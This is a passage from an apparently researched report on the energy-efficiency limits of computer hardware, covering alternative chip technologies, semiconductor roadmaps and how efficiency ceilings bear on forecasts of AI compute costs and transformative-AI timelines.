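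Fridman and colleagues tested a vortex memory bit with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips, but refrigeration considerably shrinks that advantage, as Amir (2026) notes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*. If cooling takes 1,000 W for each watt of heat removed, the advantage falls to a thousand-fold.

### Analogue and in-memory computing

An analogue chip replaces the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication with one physical process. It stores a weight as the conductance of a memory cell and applies an input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is the product of the two. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire, which gives the sum of the products. The weights stay in the memory, so the chip also saves the energy of fetching them.

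Analogue multiplication needs much more energy at higher precision. Thermal noise on a capacitor shifts its voltage by about √(kT/C), and a signal of b bits must have 2^b distinguishable levels. The signal's energy CV² must therefore be at least about 4^b × kT, which is 256 kT for 4 bits and 66,000 kT for 8. An ideal digital multiplier using 70 kT per gate would need about 4,500 kT for 4 bits and 22,000 kT for 8, so analogue multiplication has the lower minimum energy only up to about 7 bits. Converting the results back to digital form takes further energy.

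Measurements of IBM's HERMES, a research chip that computes inside phase-change memory, allow a comparison with the H100. Katti and colleagues list HERMES at 9.8 × 10¹² operations per joule in its low-precision mode and 2.5 × 10¹² in its high-precision mode. Their H100 figure counts skipped multiplications by zero; excluding those, the H100 performs 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits. HERMES is thus 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 in its low-precision mode and slightly less efficient in its high-precision mode, although its 14 nm process is much older than the H100's.

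The possible gain is much larger when generating text for one user. An H200 uses about 7.7 J per token to read a 70-billion-weight model from memory. Arrays as efficient as HERMES in its low-precision mode could do the multiplications for each token with 0.014 J, about 500 times less, if they held all the weights. But each HERMES chip holds only about 4 million weights, so the model would fill some 17,000 chips with a total area of 2.4 square metres. The 0.014 J also excludes the energy needed to move results between chips. Serving many users at once removes most of the advantage.

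The conductance of phase-change cells varies and drifts, and engineers usually train the model on ordinary hardware before loading the weights. Katti and colleagues expect chips built from these cells to suit robots and small devices first, and think data centres are unlikely to install them beside GPUs in the near term. Some digital chips that borrow from the brain have high nominal efficiency. Intel's Loihi 2, which keeps small memories next to its processing units and communicates in brief pulses, reaches 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. However, few commercial programs can use the pulses.

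### Optical computing and optical links

Light can carry a signal without charging the whole length of a wire, so optics can reduce the interconnect term in Ho and colleagues' equation. Light can also do arithmetic. A modulator multiplies by dimming a beam in proportion to a number, and a detector adds the results by collecting several beams.

Most of the energy in a photonic processor goes into the electronics at either end of the optical computation. Lightmatter, a US company, reported in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025) that its processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second while drawing 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. That is a little over half of the H100's rating at FP16, although the photonic chip used a simpler 16-bit format. The processor ran standard neural networks accurately, which is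 evidence that optical arithmetic works, but the result does not show that it saves energy.

Optical links are much closer to wide use. Data centres already connect racks with optical fibre, and manufacturers are moving the lasers' electronics next to the switching chips to shorten the electrical part of the path. NVIDIA said in 2025 that this would make its network switches 3.5 times as energy-efficient. Network and other computing equipment outside the servers accounts for about 9% of an AI site's power, so even making all of it 3.5 times as efficient would cut the total by only about 6%. Optics could save more if it replaced the links between processors and memory, but those links are shorter, so the electronics at each end account for a larger share of the energy used.

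### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Thermodynamic computers, which compute with noise, suit problems whose answer is a random sample or an average over many samples.

Rolandi and colleagues describe how such a machine inverts a matrix. The operator sets the strengths of the couplings between noisy components to match the matrix, then waits for the components to reach equilibrium. How they fluctuate together gives the inverse. The paper's lower bound on energy loss doesn't include the energy needed to set the couplings or read the fluctuations.

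Normal Computing, the New York company where two of the study's co-authors work, has used eight coupled circuits on a circuit board to invert small matrices. Extropic, another US company, builds circuits that produce random bits with adjustable odds. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), its researchers estimated that a chip of this kind could match a GPU on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They measured small random-bit circuits, but the energy estimate comes from a model of a complete chip that generates tiny pictures of clothes. The estimate is weak evidence about language models, which spend nearly all their energy on matrix multiplication and moving data rather than on random sampling.

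### The brain as a comparison

The human brain uses none of this technology and runs on about 20 W. It is evidence of what physics allows, but its computing speed can only be estimated.

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt at an estimate. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by an assumed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Since the brain runs on about 20 W, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s corresponds to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, and the full range to 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

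Frank and Edwards get a similar figure from the synapses alone. They assume 10¹⁵ synapses that each transmit 0.7 signals a second, so each signal takes 28.6 fJ. If one signal counts as one 8-bit operation, the brain performs 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Machine | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, FP8 | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, FP4 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, one operation per synaptic signal | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
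| Brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 5 × 10¹³ |
| CMOS ceiling, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹³ to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is 36 times as efficient as an H100 and about four times as efficient as a Rubin site at FP4. At the low end of his range, it is less efficient than either. The comparison favors the chips in that their figures assume peak speed, while the brain's 20 W covers its memory and all its communication in normal use. But it also overstates the brain's capacity for arithmetic, because Carlsmith's figure is the speed of a computer that could stand in for a brain, and the brain itself can't do anything like 10¹⁵ exact multiplications a second.

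### Whether the brain is near a physical limit

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to the physical limits for an irreversible computer of its size and temperature. If he is right, no conventional machine could do the same work with much less energy. His argument depends on the minimum energy a synapse and a nerve fibre need.

He argues that a synapse should be compared with an analogue multiplication of reasonable precision, not with erasing one bit. That is a fair correction, but the brain still uses about 6.7 million kT per synaptic signal, 100 times the 66,000 kT that the noise formula gives for 8 bits. A digital multiplier with 320 gates at 70 kT each would need 300 times less energy than the brain, not counting its wires.

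The energy used by wires is therefore central to the argument. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the cortex's grey matter runs on about 3 W, of which 1.67 W goes to communication and only 0.05 W to computation. Cannell models a wire as a row of cells about a nanometre long, each of which must pass a bit on reliably. This gives a minimum energy of about one electronvolt per nanometre. Chip wires use about that much, at 0.2 pJ per millimetre, or 1.2 electronvolts per nanometre.

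Critics who replied to Cannell on the forum LessWrong deny that this is a limit. They argue that a wire is a single capacitor, so at a tenth of the voltage it would use a hundredth of the energy, and its signal would still be far above thermal noise. Cables that guide an electromagnetic wave lose even less energy over long distances. On their view, the proposed limit matches chip wires only because chips happen to run at around 1 V.

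The critics are right about the physics. Cannell's view is more defensible as a claim about engineering, because low-loss cables are far thicker than nerve fibres and far fewer would fit in a skull. Transistors also switch badly at very low voltages, so a circuit at the end of the wire would have to amplify the signal. But these limits apply to particular materials and layouts, and a data centre doesn't have to be as compact as a brain.

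Frank and Edwards note that the brain's energy per synaptic signal is close to their estimate of the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic in CMOS, and they leave open whether that is a coincidence. Natural selection strongly favored saving energy, but it could only produce brains made of ions, proteins and cells that keep themselves alive. The brain's efficiency makes it more plausible that a machine could reach tens of times the H100's efficiency, but it is very weak evidence that progress would stop there.

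### Which routes could matter by 2050

New device technologies have usually taken decades to go from a working demonstration to mass production. Engineers invented CMOS logic in 1963, and it became dominant in the 1980s. Researchers at Berkeley made FinFETs in the late 1990s, and Intel put them into production in 2011. Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light took from the mid-1980s to 2019 to reach mass production. Even a new generation of ordinary transistors takes years to reach the market. IBM showed a chip made with a sub-1 nm process in June 2026, and *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company expects it on the market in five years at the earliest.

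If Ice River counts as the working demonstration of reversible computing, mass production would follow 12 to 33 years later, between 2037 and 2058. Conventional chips will keep improving in the meantime, and a rate of 30 to 35% a year would give a 23- to 37-fold gain over 12 years. That is more than has been measured for any rival in this field on a general task. A new technology will therefore struggle to attract investment until progress in conventional chips slows, which leaves less time to develop it before 2050.

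Adiabatic CMOS has the best chance of raising the efficiency limit for general arithmetic, because existing factories can make the transistors and AI work is parallel enough to run on slow ones. It still needs an efficient resonator that fits on or beside a large chip. A two- to fivefold efficiency gain over the best conventional chips is plausible by 2050, but a hundredfold gain would require nearly everything in Frank and Edwards' calculation to work at scale.

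In-memory computing could make a larger difference to text generation, where fetching weights dominates, if engineers can make the memory dense and stable enough. Optical links will almost certainly spread, but they reduce communication overhead and leave the energy of arithmetic unchanged. Superconducting logic has the best measured efficiency after accounting for refrigeration, and a central data centre could reasonably house the large refrigerator it needs. Without dense cold memory, though, it will probably remain specialised. Thermodynamic chips would matter at scale only if AI developers moved to models built around random sampling, because better hardware cannot turn matrix multiplication into a sampling problem at the precision present models use.

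## Extrapolations and industry roadmaps: when each ceiling would bind

Anyone who knows how far present chips are from a ceiling, and how fast efficiency doubles, can calculate when they would reach it:

year reached = starting year + log₂(ceiling ÷ present efficiency) × doubling time

At current rates of improvement, conventional chips would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS ceiling around 2040, and the Landauer bound between the late 2050s and the 2080s. Industry roadmaps suggest that progress will slow well before chips reach either limit.

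### Published dates for the Landauer bound

The usual date for reaching the ceiling is 2050. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) and the article *Low-level Theory* (2018) both give that date, assuming that efficiency keeps doubling every 1.57 years, as in Koomey's original trend. But the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

*Low-level Theory* estimates that the most efficient supercomputer in 2018 ran at roughly 0.0001% of the theoretical maximum, or one part in a million. By the article's figures, the machine performed 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, and a joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. If each operation erased one bit, the machine would be at one part in 20 billion. The stated percentage is right only if each operation erases about 20,000 bits, an assumption missing from the article. That number is plausible for 64-bit arithmetic,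 because a schoolbook multiplier for two 64-bit integers has about 24,000 gates.

The table shows how much the date depends on these choices. Zhang doesn't state a gap, so the table works backwards from 2050 to 2009, the last year of Koomey's data.

| Starting point | Remaining gain | Doublings | Year at 1.57-year doubling | Year at 2.6-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 supercomputer, 20,000 bits per operation | 10⁶ | 20 | 2049 | 2070 |
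| 2018 supercomputer, 1 bit per operation | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 34 | 2072 | 2107 |
| 2009, gap implied by Zhang's date | 7 × 10⁷ | 26 | 2050 | 2077 |
| 2009, Feynman's estimate | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 21 | 2042 | 2064 |

The faster trend is no longer plausible for this kind of machine. It would have raised the supercomputer record 34-fold between 2018 and 2026, but the record rose only 4.3-fold. With the slower trend, the 2050 date moves to between 2070 and 2077.

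Feynman's 1985 estimate gives an earlier date because it allows for less improvement. Koomey and colleagues cite his rule that the power a transistor uses is proportional to its length, to the ratio of that length to the distance an electron travels between collisions, and to the number of electrons. The rule has no term for wires, which now use much of a chip's energy, so an estimate based on it would overstate how much a whole chip could improve. Koomey nevertheless took the remaining gap as good news, saying in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that progress was "only limited by our cleverness, not the physics".

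The forum essay *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* predicts that energy limits will halt AI progress much sooner, in 10 to 20 years. The 20-year figure assumes that all of a chip's energy goes into switching gates. Allowing for wires and other losses reduces it to 10. The essay also lists reasons the halt could come later, such as cheaper electricity and reversible computers.

### What the roadmaps forecast

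Industry roadmaps cover only 10 to 15 years, but they forecast gains from better transistors separately from gains from better chip design. The best known is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers and universities write for the IEEE, an engineering association.

IRDS's *More Moore* chapter (2020) covers conventional chips from 2020 to 2034. It forecasts that the energy per switch will fall by only about 11% with each new generation of manufacturing process (node), while the industry's target is a cut of more than 30%. IRDS (2016) had forecast about 36% per node and described progress as on track.

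IRDS attributes the slowdown to both factors in CV². Supply voltage and capacitance have both almost stopped falling. The stray capacitance between a transistor's gate and the contacts beside it is already larger than the useful capacitance over the channel. The contacts also limit how closely transistors can be placed. IRDS expects the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, to stop shrinking at 38 nm. The channel takes 12 nm of that and the contact 14 nm, which leaves 12 nm for everything else, including insulation.

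According to the IRDS, steep-subthreshold devices are the only remaining way to keep cutting power from 2026 to 2034. These transistors switch off more sharply than the usual 60 mV limit allows. Most candidates are slower than CMOS at normal voltages, so a chip would need more of them working in parallel.

The 2022 edition, as Ho and colleagues cite it, implies no faster progress. It projects that by 2037 the gate pitch will fall from 48 to 38 nm, the supply voltage will be 0.6 V, and the capacitance of a given length of wire will not fall. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate pitch and the voltage starts at 0.7 V, the energy to charge a wire falls by a factor of 1.7 in 15 years, an efficiency gain of less than 4% a year.

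IRDS also forecasts the performance of a whole processor with a fixed footprint of 80 mm². Throughput would rise 14-fold by 2034 if designers could solve the heat problem, but only 3.8-fold if the chip had to keep the same power density. With area and power density both fixed, total power is fixed too, so computation per joule would also rise 3.8-fold, or 10% a year over 14 years.

The newest detailed roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and other chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions. Node names no longer describe any physical length. A common measure of density is the gate pitch times the height of a standard cell, a ready-made block of a few transistors that designers use to build circuits.

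| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | Now | 48 | 132 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 0.31 |

Almost all the shrinkage after 2030 is in cell height. From about 2033, imec expects chipmakers to stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS gate instead of placing them side by side. Density would rise 3.2-fold by 2038. If wires shorten with the square root of the area, they become 1.8 times shorter, and at a constant voltage the energy to charge them falls by the same factor. This amounts to an efficiency gain of 5% a year, close to the IRDS figures.

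Imec's plans extend beyond 2038. Wccftech reports that they include ruthenium wires from the early 2030s, separated by air gaps that would lower capacitance, and transistors made from two-dimensional materials between 2043 and 2046. Ho and colleagues' ceiling excludes engineered nanomaterials, so it may not apply to those transistors.

The roadmaps may underestimate how far voltage can fall. Lammers reports in the trade publication Semiconductor Digest that the transistors in TSMC's new 2 nm process perform especially well below 0.6 V, the level the 2022 roadmap projected for 2037. Running a circuit at 0.5 V instead of 0.6 V would save about 30% of its switching energy. But chip designers who want speed will still choose a higher voltage.

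### Goals for faster progress

The US government wants much faster improvement than the roadmaps forecast. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022), companies and research bodies pledged to make semiconductors 1,000 times more energy-efficient over two decades, under a programme called Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2). After a year of consultation, Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) set out a draft plan in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*. EES2 held a meeting on the "next 1000X" at Stanford University in September 2026.

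A thousandfold gain in 20 years means doubling every two years, or 41% growth a year. SLAC, the national laboratory that hosts the programme's website, gives the deadline as 2040, which would require 47% growth a year from 2022.

The industry is behind this schedule when precision is held fixed. NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 performs about 2.3 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100 of 2022, while the goal called for a doubling. Whole sites have improved slightly faster. Eight H100s in a 10 kW server perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FP16 operations per joule, including Epoch AI's allowances for networking and cooling. The Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹², a 3.2-fold gain in about four years, while the goal required a fourfold one.

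A thousand times the H100's efficiency would be about five times Ho and colleagues' central ceiling for FP16, so conventional arithmetic circuits are unlikely to provide the whole gain. EES2 could still meet its goal through lower precision, less data movement or new kinds of device, and SLAC says the programme covers more than shrinking flat transistors.

Companies can report large efficiency gains that don't show how close circuits are to a physical ceiling. AMD set out in 2014 to make its laptop processors 25 times more efficient by 2020 and reported a 31.7-fold gain, a doubling every 1.2 years. The target was for typical use, when a laptop is mostly idle, so AMD could make much of the gain by cutting the power wasted while the processor waits. NVIDIA claims up to 30 times more agentic work per megawatt from one generation to the next, but most of that gain can't come from more efficient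 arithmetic.

The next table converts these forecasts and goals to yearly rates, assuming a new node every three years, which is now the usual interval according to Tom's Hardware.

| Forecast, target or measurement | Growth per year | Gain over 24 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRDS 2020, 11% less energy per switch per node | 4% | 2.5 |
| IRDS 2020, processor at constant power density | 10% | 10 |
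| Industry target, 30% less energy per switch per node | 13% | 17 |
| IRDS 2016, 36% less energy per switch per node | 16% | 35 |
| AI chips and systems, measured at recent rates | 30–35% | 540–1,300 |
| EES2 goal | 41% | 4,100 |

Even if the industry met its own target at every node, better transistors would supply less than half of the recent growth in efficiency. Chip design would have to supply the rest, and some of its largest savings are nearly used up.

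### How past roadmaps turned out

The clearest failed forecast was about leakage. In the early 2000s the IRDS's predecessor, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the late 2000s. Ho and colleagues give the figures behind this concern. Leakage was about 0.01% of switching power when chip features were 1 micrometre across and about 10% at 100 nm, so a tenfold shrink had raised the ratio a thousandfold. On that trend, leakage would match switching power at about 46 nm, and the industry reached 45 nm around 2007.

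Leakage did not come to dominate power use as projected. A 2013 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that switching still used most of the power, and a 2014 study put leakage at less than 2% of a processor's energy. The projection was reasonable for the transistor design of the time, but chipmakers had anticipated the problem and changed the design, most notably by adopting FinFETs.

Forecasts of when shrinking would end have also been too early. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that IRDS engineers expected traditional scaling to last until about 2024. By 2020, IRDS had moved the date to about 2028, with no room for two-dimensional shrinking after 2031. Imec now expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking from about 2030, except for one small reduction in 2038.

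Yet the shrinking itself has been slower than forecast. In 2020, IRDS expected the gate pitch to reach its final 38 nm by about 2031. Imec now projects 42 nm for that year and 39 nm only in 2038. The expected arrival of stacked transistors has slipped from 2028 to 2033. IRDS was roughly right about when FinFETs would give way to nanosheet transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. It expected FinFETs to last until 2025, and nanosheets have arrived with the 2 nm generation.

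Past roadmaps have therefore underestimated how long progress would last and overestimated its pace. They also leave out most of what chip designers do. FP16 efficiency rose about threefold between the A100 and the B200, which came out four years apart. At the 4% a year implied by the IRDS forecast, it would have risen by less than a fifth. The difference is probably due partly to the forecast being too low for those years and partly to design improvements.

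### The years in which each ceiling would bind

The next table extrapolates FP16 efficiency from the B200 in 2024. The 40% and 29% columns use Epoch AI's two conflicting rates (doubling times of 2.06 and 2.7 years). The 35% column uses the top of the range that best fits recent measurements. The Landauer rows assume either that ordinary gates erase every intermediate bit (about 1,400 bits for a 16-bit schoolbook multiplier) or that an operation erases only 20 bits.

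| Ceiling at FP16 | FLOP/J | Multiple of B200 | Doublings | 40% a year | 35% a year | 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the H100 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 6 | 2.6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation below centre | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 25 | 4.7 | 2034 | 2035 | 2037 |
| Ho and colleagues, centre | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 126 | 7.0 | 2038 | 2040 | 2043 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation above centre | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 630 | 9.3 | 2043 | 2045 | 2049 |
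| Landauer bound, 1,400 bits per operation | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 110,000 | 16.7 | 2058 | 2063 | 2069 |
| Landauer bound, 20 bits per operation | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 million | 22.9 | 2071 | 2077 | 2086 |

Every CMOS ceiling in the table binds before 2050, even at the slowest growth rate. A tenfold error in a ceiling moves the date by only seven to nine years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. For the central CMOS estimate, the choice of growth rate matters less than the height of the ceiling. Changing the rate shifts the date by about 5 years, while moving the ceiling from one standard deviation below the central estimate to one above shifts it by 9 to 12 years. The growth rate matters more for the Landauer bound, because reaching it takes many more doublings.

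The Landauer dates are similar for 8-bit arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gap to the Landauer limit was 6.5 orders of magnitude in 2025. Closing it would take 21.6 doublings, which would be complete between 2070 and 2083. The CMOS dates are somewhat later for 4-bit arithmetic. A Rubin site at FP4 is about 340 times below Ho and colleagues' ceiling and, starting from 2026, would reach it between 2043 and 2049.

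These dates are for peak efficiency. Cutting waste could keep delivered efficiency rising for several years after the peak had stalled.

The lowest ceiling, ten times the H100's efficiency, can be tested soon. If chips are still gaining 30% a year in FP16 efficiency after 2031, without adiabatic circuits or another departure from conventional CMOS, that ceiling was too low. The higher estimates can't be tested this way until the mid-2030s at the earliest.

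If nothing stopped the trend, a successor to the B200 would perform between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FP16 operations per joule in 2050, depending on the growth rate. This is 6 to 50 times Ho and colleagues' central ceiling, but the Landauer bound for ordinary gates is still 17 to 140 times higher. The Landauer bound would therefore not directly limit any of these trends before 2050.

### A sharp stop or a gradual slowdown

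The table assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate until it hits the ceiling, which is unlikely. On a logistic curve, growth slows noticeably only as efficiency nears the ceiling. Starting from the B200, with efficiency initially growing 35% a year, chips would reach half of the central ceiling in 2040 and 90% of it in 2047.

Zhang argues for a slowdown that has already begun. The wall is soft at first, he writes, and becomes harder. He replaces the exponential trend with one in which the logarithm of performance grows as

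t ÷ ln t

where t is the number of years since 1943. He applies the same formula to energy efficiency and concludes that chips will reach the Landauer limit later than 2050, though he doesn't say when. He bets that the formula will hold for another 20 years.

Zhang's formula predicts too little slowdown. Its growth rate is proportional to (ln t − 1) ÷ (ln t)², so the doubling time lengthens by only 17% between 1975 and 2026, and by another 4% by 2050. The measured doubling time has lengthened by at least half since the 1970s. A smooth curve of this kind doesn't capture the break in the trend after 2000, when voltages stopped falling.

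Memory chips have had similar breaks. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits its author's earlier claim that trends tend to stop suddenly and for physical reasons. SRAM, the fast memory on processors, did suddenly stop shrinking. Progress in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, instead slowed suddenly and sharply, then continued fairly steadily. The author now thinks such details matter more than the original claim suggested.

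Logic seems more likely to follow DRAM than SRAM. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, conclude from trends in speed and energy that CMOS progress may slow but will not stop soon. In the roadmaps, energy per switch is still falling in the 2030s, but only by a few per cent a year. Efficiency growth of 30 to 35% a year now depends heavily on design. If design savings ran out, growth would fall towards the rate that better transistors alone can provide, and this could happen however far hardware still was from the CMOS ceiling.

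The last table compares where these paths would lead by 2050. In the two slower paths, design gains end in 2030, a date chosen only for illustration.

| Path from the B200 in 2024 | Gain by 2050 | Central CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 35% a year with no ceiling | 2,400 | Passed in 2040 |
| 35% a year, then a sudden stop | 126 | Reached in 2040 |
| Logistic curve starting at 35% a year | 120 | 95% reached by 2050 |
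| 35% a year to 2030, then 10% | 41 | Reached about 2062 |
| 35% a year to 2030, then 4% | 13 | Reached after 2100 |

On the slower paths, in the last two rows, a chip in 2050 is still well below the central ceiling, so halving or doubling that ceiling would not change the result. It would change the second and third rows by about a factor of two. Only a ceiling near the bottom of the plausible range, at ten times the H100's efficiency, would matter on every path, because chips would reach it by about 2030.

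## How forecasts of compute growth depend on the ceilings

Most AI forecasts predict computation per dollar or total computation, and many leave out computation per joule. Energy then only limits how cheap computation can become or how many chips the world can power. Before 2040, the CMOS ceiling matters less to these forecasts than the electricity supply, because companies are increasing AI computation mainly by adding power and, at the present rate, would run short of electricity before they reached the ceiling.

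### Cotra's forecast of prices

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It tries to predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when a developer could afford it.

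She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years until it reached a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would reach the ceiling in 2078, after a 2.5-million-fold increase.

The halving time was a compromise between the slower fall in prices from 2008 to 2018 and the faster trend before it, which had lasted longer and survived several changes of hardware. Cotra also expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips specialised for AI, with a factor of three from more efficient communication and a factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra as calling the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. Cotra trusted them only to about 2040 and had not read the industry's roadmaps.

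### How electricity prices limit FLOP per dollar

Computation costs money for both hardware and electricity:

cost per FLOP = hardware cost per FLOP + (price per joule ÷ FLOP/J)

Even if hardware were free, electricity would still cost money. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ J, so Cotra's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar requires at least 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. That is about 100 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS ceiling at FP16, and six times their estimate at FP4.

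The table shows the most computation a dollar could buy at each ceiling, and when Cotra's trend would reach that ceiling. The projection in the last column starts from 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, her revised figure from 2022.

| Ceiling | FLOP/J | FLOP per dollar, free hardware | Year reached, 2020 forecast | Year reached, 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2051 | 2043 |
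| Ho and colleagues, centre, FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² | 2062 | 2054 |
| Ho and colleagues, centre, FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2072 | 2064 |
| Needed for Cotra's cap | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 2078 | 2070 |

Cotra's cap is physically possible, since the Landauer bound for ordinary gates at FP16 is about nine times higher than the cap requires. But reaching the cap would take either a successor to CMOS or electricity at a hundredth of the assumed price. Cotra expected new kinds of hardware to contribute eventually and named optical, three-dimensional, reversible and quantum computing as candidates.

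Cotra's original forecast hardly conflicts with the central ceiling before 2050. It implies that a dollar would buy 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050, and with chips at that ceiling the electricity would cost 4 cents. With chips ten times as efficient as the H100, the electricity would cost 81 cents, leaving 19 cents for hardware. These figures assume that chips run at peak speed and that nothing else at the site uses power. If a data centre still delivered only 16% of its chips' rated computation per joule, the central ceiling would allow 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per dollar, and her original trend would reach it in 2055.

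One critic varied the point at which hardware stops improving in Cotra's model. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if price-performance improved 144-fold, 52% if it improved 864-fold, and 66% if it improved 86,400-fold, compared with 78% under Cotra's own cap. The central CMOS ceiling at FP16 allows roughly a 100,000-fold improvement on her 2020 price, so it would lower that probability from 78% to around 66%.

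A hundredfold error in the cap has little effect because Cotra was very unsure how much computation TAI would need. Her distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts predicted risks to humanity. One question was about the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered it.

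Hadshar converts their median answers into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price of compute halving every 4.1 years until 2050. Their most optimistic and pessimistic answers imply halving times of 2.6 and 7.5 years. On the median path, a dollar buys about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2050, a seventh of Cotra's original figure.

Some teams expected slow progress because of physical limits. One argued that prices would stay high if manufacturing limits slowed Moore's law, parallel computing also reached its limits and no new technology took over. Another cited the IRDS roadmap. Other reasons forecasters gave for slow progress were a possible war over Taiwan and weak demand for more efficient chips. Those who expected faster progress pointed to optical, reversible and three-dimensional circuits, or to the faster price falls of earlier decades.

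Limits on computation per joule can't justify a forecast this low. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar requires only 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J if hardware is free, barely more than an H100 provides. Manufacturing costs could still keep compute that expensive, but some of the pessimism came from faulty data on current prices. On one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty data, many of them relying on an outdated price list. As a result, most of the team predicted future prices higher than existing chips had already achieved.

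With the superforecasters' median answers, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 20% that developers could afford to train TAI by 2050, compared with 46% on her own assumptions. The largest cause of the difference is spending on the biggest training run, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years. Their trend implies a run costing about $130 million in 2040, while Cotra expected $100 billion. The two forecasts of hardware prices for that year differ by only a factor of 2.4.

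The superforecasters themselves put the probability well below 20%. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, about a tenth of what the model gives with their inputs.

### How the price forecasts have fared

The price of computation has fallen faster than in either forecast. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by bits of precision, so doubling the speed by halving the precision does not count as an improvement.

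By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. If chips run for three years at 40% of peak speed, each dollar buys 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is eight times Cotra's original forecast for 2025 and slightly below her 2022 revision. On the same assumptions, an H100 at its 2024 price of $28,000 would give 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about twice the superforecasters' median for 2024.

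Three years is a short period, though, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the overall growth rate is 36% to 66% a year.

Prices can also fall without any progress in physics. By the end of 2025, Google got almost six times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as NVIDIA's customers got from an H100. This is partly because Google pays close to the manufacturing cost, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

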